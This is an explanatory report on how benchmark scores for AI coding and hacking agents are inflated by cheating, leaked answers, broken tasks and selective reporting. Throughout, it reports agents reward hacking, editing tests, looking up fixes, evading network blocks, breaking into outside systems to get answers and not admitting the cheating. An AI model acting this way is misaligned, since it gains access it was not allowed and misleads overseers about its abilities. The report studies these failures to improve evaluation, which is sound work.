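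| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Caused the required damage without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

CAISI counted a pass as cheating if it defeated the evaluator's purpose, whatever the model intended.

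These low rates are the best evidence for the view that the danger is mostly theoretical. But they are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. According to CAISI, all five false repairs on SWE-bench Verified came from one OpenAI model, o4-mini. That is 1% of its 498 runs, which could matter when two models' scores are one percentage point apart. On Cybench, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 passed by finding answers online.

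Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model that CAISI checked tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores those files before scoring. So the low rates of successful cheating partly reflect defences that happened to work.

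The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at newer models in July 2026 and reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all of them tried to cheat in at least some of its cybersecurity tests, although nobody had prompted them to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and one of them, GPT-5.4, had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

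AISI's 14.1% counts all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, while CAISI's table counts only successes, so the difference between the figures doesn't show that cheating has tripled. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. Scores can therefore be accurate even when agents often try to cheat, but only if someone reviews the records, which AISI says slows its work.

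There doesn't seem to be an easier way to catch cheating than reading the records of agents' runs. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Even a careful reading of one record can miss failures. Wang and colleagues cite work by Adam Stein and others that found some failures become visible only when a reviewer compares many runs.

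Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how developers train each model. But CAISI cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

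The two results may be compatible. A model stuck on an impossible task can pass only by cheating, while AISI's ordinary tests usually have an honest solution. The most extreme behaviour came in an AISI test that was impossible by accident, when the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, cheating will be concentrated on the hardest tasks in a benchmark. Those tasks also separate the best models from each other, so a low average rate of cheating would be less reassuring than it looks.

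### Cheating by the harness

The people who submit an agent to a leaderboard can cheat too, by building the answers into its harness. The team that runs Terminal-Bench gives a run zero if the model exploits a loophole, such as finding a solution online, but removes the whole entry if the submitter changes the benchmark to help the agent or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

OpenBlock's agent OB-1 contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The team removed it, and the company apologised publicly. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier entry, and said it had not known this counted as cheating. Another agent, QuantFlow's Pilot, copied each task's tests into the agent's working environment. QuantFlow said this was an accident left over from its own testing software, and the team invited the company to submit again.

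ForgeCode's agent is harder to classify. Its harness requires it to begin each task by writing itself a file of notes, but the agent downloaded the solution during several runs and put it in the notes. Terminal-Bench gave those runs zero and let the rest of the entry stand, as it does with reward hacking.

The score is equally wrong in both cases. If the answers are in the harness, the cheating ends when the same model runs in a different harness, but a model that has learned to look for answers may do so in any harness, and perhaps in real work. If a leaderboard lists only pass rates, readers can't distinguish these cases from each other or from honest work. Terminal-Bench therefore now requires a full record of every passing run and has an AI judge read them all.

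### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also be too common to correct for. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks so that METR knows how long each one takes. The model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it reaches 50%. A simple curve of this kind is

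p = h / (h + t)

where t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR had three ways to treat such runs:

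| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 30, fails without cheating in 40 and cheats in the other 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those runs are left out (30 of 70), and 60% if cheating counts as success. Solving the formula for the time horizon h gives h = 16 × p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the horizon is 6.9, 12 or 24 hours, respectively.

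We want to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. In this example, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many of the 30 tasks the model could have done honestly. Each of METR's rules amounts to a guess about that number.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done any of those tasks. This is METR's normal rule, and it means a model gains nothing by cheating. But a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly, which makes the result too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to notice counts as success.

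Counting cheating as success instead assumes that the model could have done every one of those tasks, so the resulting figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is almost certainly too high. It is also an extrapolation that mostly reflects the shape of the fitted curve. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, because the set provides too little information about longer work.

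Excluding the runs in which the model cheated is fair only if cheating has nothing to do with difficulty. If the model cheats when it is stuck, the excluded runs are mostly ones it would have failed, and the remaining runs make it look too good. In Sol's case, excluding them also removed all the data on several long tasks that METR considered especially informative. That is why the confidence interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

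METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A model that cheats this much on one set of tasks may have cheated on others, and the trend can't show whether a particular model is an exception.

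Sol's high cheating rate may not be due entirely to the model. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. To find out what the model would have done without the shortcut, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, because better statistics can't recover that information from the existing runs.

### Is finding an exploit a capability?

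Beating the grader can take real ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test of hacking skill, its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. It concluded that abilities seen in such tests do apply in real-world settings. A test that recorded only a failure would hide the ability these models showed.

A benchmark score supports a claim about a particular skill. An agent that passes a bug-fixing test by changing the reported results has shown that it can find a flaw in the testing software, but not that it can fix the bug. Under Miller and colleagues' causal definition, this is gaming, however much skill it took.

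The score isn't a good measure of exploit-finding either, because some exploits take no skill. An agent could pass some TAU-bench tasks by doing nothing. CAISI found that GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model than Sol, passed a CVE-Bench task by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding. Passing within the rules would have been harder, even for an expert hacker. Measuring how well agents find exploits requires a test designed for that purpose, with a range of weaknesses whose difficulty is known.

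Hacking benchmarks are a harder case because breaking into systems is the skill they are meant to test. An agent that steals the answers has shown that it can break into the place where they were stored, but not that it can exploit the particular weaknesses in the test. The next agent may also face a better-protected answer file. The break-in is important evidence about the agent, but it should be described separately and not counted in the percentage of tasks solved.

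The line between skill and cheating is much less clear when an agent does ordinary research. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a graphics program for a Terminal-Bench task. It searched the web, found a well-known small program that solves a similar problem, and used it for ideas without copying it. Good programmers do this routinely, so a benchmark that forbade it would penalise a useful habit. But the same search could have turned up a complete solution, and then the test would have measured only the agent's ability to search.

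Such a search is legitimate if the score is meant to show whether an agent with web access can deliver a working program, but not if it is meant to show whether the agent can work out the program itself. Benchmark makers could settle this in advance by stating what agents may use, but many haven't. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The documentation didn't clearly specify whether agents should have access, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published records.

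## How leaked answers raised scores on coding benchmarks

Access to the web matters most when a test's answers are already online. Researchers build SWE-bench and its successors, the best-known tests of coding agents, from bugs that programmers have fixed in public. Agents have raised their scores on these tests by remembering the fixes or looking them up, although they could have solved many of the tasks without doing either.

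### Tasks made from bugs already fixed

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, each set up like the repair of the calendar bug.

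This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but every task has a published answer. The fix is in the project's current code, in later releases and often in release notes. A model may have read it during training (contamination). An agent may also find it during the test (answer lookup) by searching the web, or by searching its local copy of the project if that copy includes later history.

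Jimenez and colleagues considered this risk. When they gave models the right files to edit, most did about as well on problems fixed after the start of 2023 as on older ones, so the researchers thought models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer versions of the code. But even the best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks. A model that solves fewer than one task in twenty has shown little skill or memory, so we can't learn much from this comparison.

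### What models remembered

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each task, and published a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the tasks that models still often failed.

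The auditors selected 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). This rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because the auditors selected the 138 for their difficulty.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the agent could not have known. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one project had fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

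Such flaws lower the scores of agents that do the work and favour agents that have seen the answer. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass without having seen the answers, an agent that hadn't seen them could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 96.6% for Claude Opus 5 with internet access off. To reach that score, a model has to pass at least 65 of the 82 flawed tasks. Opus 5 may have remembered the fixes, though it may also have guessed some of the missing requirements, and the auditors may have judged some tasks too harshly.

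OpenAI found that its own model GPT-5.2 had used memorized information in this way. The tests for one task in Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix after seeing a fragment of the description, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced a fix, including its line numbers, from the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another AI model checked the strongest cases for hints. These examples prove that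 the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

An earlier experiment suggests that the models remembered more than a few tasks. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only a problem report and the project's name, and asked which file needed fixing. Models answered correctly up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% of the time on tasks from other projects. Those projects included NumPy and PyTorch, which are also old, popular and public, so general familiarity with open-source code doesn't explain the difference well.

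Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring how much this familiarity adds to a score. They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does, by rewording the problem reports, rearranging and rewriting some of the code, and renaming files, classes and functions, so that a name like QuerySet became LedgerSuite. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points for the four models they tested, none of which was among the strongest. Renaming usually lowered scores the most, and rewording the reports had very little effect.

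Some of this loss comes from working in unfamiliar code rather than from losing access to memorised answers. A programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly in a disguised copy of it, and knowing Django isn't cheating. On one task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 but arrived at the same fix.

Chen and colleagues also tried the disguise on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, to check that it didn't simply make the work harder. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence. On the older tasks, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes with the disguise. A similar loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five successes, which chance could hide.

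Some developers now try to exclude memorised tasks from their scores. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and leaving the suspicious ones out of headline scores.

### A replacement with its own flaws

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to keep its answers out of training data when they built it. They took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how companies can reuse the code, because they expected AI developers to avoid such code for legal reasons. They also bought private code from startups. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 276 commercial tasks based on the startups' code, and 858 tasks that Scale AI keeps secret to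 check for overfitting later.

SWE-Bench Pro's licensing may have reduced contamination. OpenAI's February audit found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could write out a complete fix from memory. But a licence can't stop an agent from looking up the fix during the test.

Early scores were much lower on private code from startups than on public code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The private code may have been harder, so the drop alone is not evidence of contamination. However, the gap between the two models grew from 0.9 percentage points on public tasks to 6.6 on private ones.

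OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise would be 37 points instead of 57 if measured from the 43.6% that Deng and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision reviewed them and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by engineers, five per task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

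The 80.3% score means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 passes came from broken tasks. The engineers marked about 69 tasks as broken because the tests checked too little, which makes passing easier. At least 36 passes therefore came from tasks with some other flaw, such as a hidden requirement. To pass those, the model must have guessed what the tests checked for, remembered it or found it somewhere.

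OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down this benchmark. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, its model GPT-5.5 scored 59.4%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5%. But Scale AI's own later review supports the criticism. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks (66%).

Dan and colleagues classified 403 of the 480 as having flaws that could make a correct solution fail. More than half of these could be fixed by changing only the grading files. Another 56 had flaws that made passing easier, and the remaining 21 fitted neither group.

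Flaws that help agents were also common in the original SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a review of 251 solutions that an early GPT-4 agent produced. The review found that the problem report contained the complete fix in 32.67% of cases, and that 12.75% of the solutions were wrong but passed anyway. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review passing solutions and found that even a correct one may not be good enough for them.

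### Cursor closes the leaks

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, measured how often agents pass by looking up the published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI reviewer that read the records of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort, without being told which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's stored history. Of the successful runs, 63% used a retrieved fix.

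Agents sometimes worked out that an answer must exist. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The copy of jq on the agent's machine already included the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then ran the tests again with the leaks closed. It replaced each project's history with a single snapshot and blocked the internet, except for the registries from which programmers install software packages. These are the results at maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses projects in several programming languages:

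| Model | Normal harness | Leaks closed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the normal harness but by only 6.0 with the leaks closed. The retained gain is 6.0/14.8, or 0.40. It was 0.52 from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and 0.25 from 4.7 to 4.8.

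These figures are rough, because Jain gives no margins of error and the result changes with the effort setting. At "high" effort, which is below the maximum, the retained gain from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 was 0.58. But Opus 4.8 scored highest in both harnesses, so the leaks seem to have inflated an improvement that was partly real.

Scores fell more on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

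### Could the agent have solved the tasks anyway?

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, yet closing the leaks removed only about a sixth of them. It must have been able to solve many of the tasks it looked up. A short calculation gives an estimate:

- In the normal harness it passed 87.1% of 731 tasks, or 637.
- It used a retrieved fix in 63% of those, or 401, and passed the other 236 without one.
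- With the leaks closed it passed 73.0% of the tasks, or 534.
- If it still passed the same 236, the remaining 298 passes came from the tasks it had looked up.

So it could solve 298 of 401, or about three quarters, without the published fix. This assumes that its other successes would stand and that it gained no new ones by luck. If it lost 20 of the 236 in the second run, the share would be 79%. If it instead passed 20 tasks it had failed before, the share would be 69%.

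Dan and colleagues made a more direct check while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed frontier model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. It may have failed some of the others by chance, since agents don't always repeat a success.

Looking up an answer is therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't have worked it out. Under METR's normal rule for time horizons, which counts cheating as failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored 32%, from the 236 passes without a retrieved fix. It scored 73% in the rerun. On this benchmark, counting every lookup as a failure would have been a much bigger mistake than ignoring the lookups.

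But the answers still added about 14 points, though not evenly across models. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing, so the leaks made the difference between the two models look larger than it was. That would have misled a buyer comparing the models or a researcher measuring a year's progress, even though most of the lookups were unnecessary.

Dan and colleagues also describe a larger effect in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark by Zheng and others. Blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 percentage points.

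### How far to trust Cursor's figures

Cursor has a stake in these results, because its model Composer competes with Claude and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, and a company trying to make its own model look good would be very unlikely to publish that.

Blocking web access also removes legitimate help, such as documentation or the code of packages the project depends on. Some of the 14.1-point drop may therefore come from working without these references.

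Answers could still leak through the package registries that Cursor allowed, which can contain later releases of the same software with the bug already fixed. Adams and colleagues report that one agent in their work at Poolside tried to download a published version of Astropy, an astronomy package, to copy a file from it. Removing the web and the history also doesn't remove fixes the model has memorized, so 73.0% may still be too high as a measure of what Opus 4.8 can work out for itself.

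The stored history contained answers partly because Cursor was using outdated copies of the SWE-bench environments. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed future changes from the official versions. The history was a smaller problem than the web, where the reviewer found far more lookups.

### The same leaks in other harnesses

Cursor's results suggest that Opus 4.6 hardly used the leaks, but Gupta and colleagues at Amazon found otherwise. They ran 13 models on SWE-Bench Pro with the internet off, once with the projects' later history available and once without it. Without the history, Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each lost more than three points, and the other ten models' scores changed by about a point or less.

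The retained gains between successive models vary widely:

| Older and newer model | Rise with future history | Rise without it | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 5.9 points | 6.0 points | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 3.5 points | −0.1 points | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 2.9 points | −3.1 points | −1.09 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.20 |

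Accounting for leaked answers left the gain from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 intact but erased the next Sonnet's gain. Opus 4.6, which had beaten its predecessor, now trailed it. The gains are small and each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the share of each gain that remained is very uncertain. But all three of the newer models whose gains shrank had read the accepted fix in the repository's history, and passed, in 4% to 5% of their tasks.

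The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, got a different result for the same two Opus models. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports runs with the stored history hidden and GitHub blocked. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, close to the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's 53.4%. With these leaks closed, the newer model led by 5.3 points, compared with 1.8 in Anthropic's figures. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's harness, three points below the reported figure, but 50.5% in the simpler harness that CAIS used for the Claude models.

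Differences between harnesses probably explain much of this disagreement. Gupta and colleagues used prompts that encourage models to use their tools heavily, which gives an agent more chances to come across the fix. They also told some models to study the project's history before editing anything. With that instruction, the score of Qwen3.6 27B, a small open model, rose from 51.4% to 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when the future history was removed. Jain also notes that models tried to find answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

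This makes it hard to accept Jain's conclusion that newer and more sophisticated models generally cheat more. In Cursor's own tests, GPT models had smaller gaps, and Composer had a larger one than the stronger Opus 4.8. On Scale AI's repaired tasks, the newer Claude Opus 5 had network access but contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The repairs had made the tasks fairer, so the agent may have gotten stuck less often.

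In all these experiments, a finished model happened to use a leak, but Poolside's model, whose score jumped over a weekend, had learned during training to look for answers. When the team removed the stored history, the agent tried to copy the project from GitHub, and after they blocked GitHub, it searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries. Adams and colleagues give no corrected score, so their account doesn't show how much of the jump was real.

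### Scores after the repairs

Scale AI's repaired benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, addresses both the leaks and the broken tasks. During a test, the agent can contact only the model that runs it, and the project's history no longer contains the fix. Software engineers spent 404 hours checking suspicious tasks. When they changed a task's description, another engineer who hadn't seen the original description had to solve the task from the new one alone.

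The grader also applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project. This was needed because some agents that couldn't download a software package had forged one on their own machine, which let them pass there. In another run, a Gemini model tried to send a request out by disguising it as traffic to the permitted address, but the block stopped it.

Scores rose after the leaks were closed. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, compared with 79.5% of the original 731 in Gupta and colleagues' harness. Removing bad tasks can't account for the whole rise. Even if Opus 5 had failed all 89 discarded tasks, its 581 original passes would be only 90.5% of 642. The rest of the rise must come from the repairs, the different harness or luck.

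Scale AI used failed runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find tasks that needed repair, so the tasks these two models failed got more scrutiny than the ones they passed. This would tend to raise their scores. But Kimi K3, an open model that had no part in that step, scored 97.5% on the repaired version, so flaws in the benchmark seem to have caused most of the failures on the old version.

For the strongest models, the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro seem to have lowered scores more than the leaks raised them. Comparisons between models on the old version are still unreliable, because some models used the leaks and others did not. The new version can't separate the best models either, since the top two differ by 0.3 points.

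Models may also have memorised the fixes, because the bugs in V2 come from public projects and programmers had fixed them before these models were trained. Blocking the network can't remove what a model has already learned, so benchmark makers have begun to write new problems instead of collecting old ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a test with 100 original tasks, 76 of which are kept private.

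## How the choice of settings and variants changes a reported score

Even on a benchmark with no leaks or broken tasks, developers choose which version of a model to submit, how many attempts it gets, how long it reasons and which harness it runs in. Any of these choices can change a score by far more than the 0.3 points that separate the top two models on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

### Picking the best of several versions

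Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would solve 80% of all tasks of the kind in a benchmark. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, the standard error of one score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

If the ten errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, above the true level. Errors among versions of one model are usually correlated, and a correlation of ρ multiplies this excess by √(1 − ρ), which is one half when ρ is 0.75.

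| Versions tried | Advantage if errors are independent | Advantage if errors correlate at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |

Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes this advantage, but rerunning it on the same 500 tasks removes only the part that varies from run to run.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Meta tested 27 model versions in one month on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

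*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score they liked best. The paper reports 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and 43 including the leaderboard for images. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

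The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Luck alone could plausibly produce a benefit of about that size. By a rough calculation, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high before any new votes.

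Singh's team also submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The gap is ordinary noise, as Arena says, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from it.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is probably not all luck. Arena considers choosing the higher-scoring version useful because it helps developers find their best model. New votes won't erase a lead that comes from a real difference between versions, so the lead's value depends on whether the voters' preferences match what other users need.

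Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They also trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% for the copy trained without Arena data to 49.9% for the copy trained on 70% Arena data. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

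Arena objects that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show a gain among human voters. MMLU is also a poor second test, because practice at conversation is unlikely to improve factual knowledge. The experiment does show that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions. Many of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena has its reputation to defend.

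The Llama 4 episode involved more than selection, because Meta submitted a version customised to please voters and released a different one. In April 2025 its Maverick model rose to second place, but people who tried it were not impressed, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The leaderboard's operator said in a statement, reprinted by the blog Birchtree, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the submitted version was customised. More votes could not have corrected the ranking, because voters would still have been judging a version the public couldn't use.

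Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena proposed instead that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the luck from these scores, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions a company had tried.

### More attempts and more reasoning

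The number of attempts matters as much as the number of versions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by 32 points when both models get one attempt, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would increase the lead to 43.

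If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. The actual figure was much lower because Sol kept failing the same tasks. Extra attempts help most on tasks that a model can already solve some of the time. They are useful in practice only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

Programming problems often come with example tests that an agent can use to check its program. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used these tests to compare a much simpler agent with several elaborate ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. The elaborate agents' designers credited their high scores to features such as planning and reflecting on mistakes. The simpler agent asked the same model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time.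 It did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents, one of which cost over 50 times more to run. The researchers accept that reflection may still help on harder work, but the original scores gave little evidence that it had helped on HumanEval.

Most current models also let users choose how much the model reasons before acting. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36.

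With higher reasoning effort, accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 combinations. The claim in the paper's abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong. If effort made no difference, about half the combinations would still score lower by chance, and ties would add a few more to the count. So extra reasoning didn't reliably help these models, but this result is weak evidence that it hurt them.

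Choosing the effort level gives developers another way to pick the best score. OpenAI states in its announcement that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If a model's true score were the same at five effort levels, and each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

### Changing the harness

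In HAL's results, a harness built for a particular benchmark usually scored higher than a general-purpose one running the same model. The specialized harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

The best harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's did better in one called SeeAct. The choice of a single standard harness may therefore decide which model scores highest. Kapoor and colleagues also point to two runs on this benchmark that cost $171 and $1,577, a ninefold difference, with accuracies two points apart. But the cheaper run used GPT-5 and the other used Claude Sonnet 4, so the harness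 may not explain the whole difference in cost.

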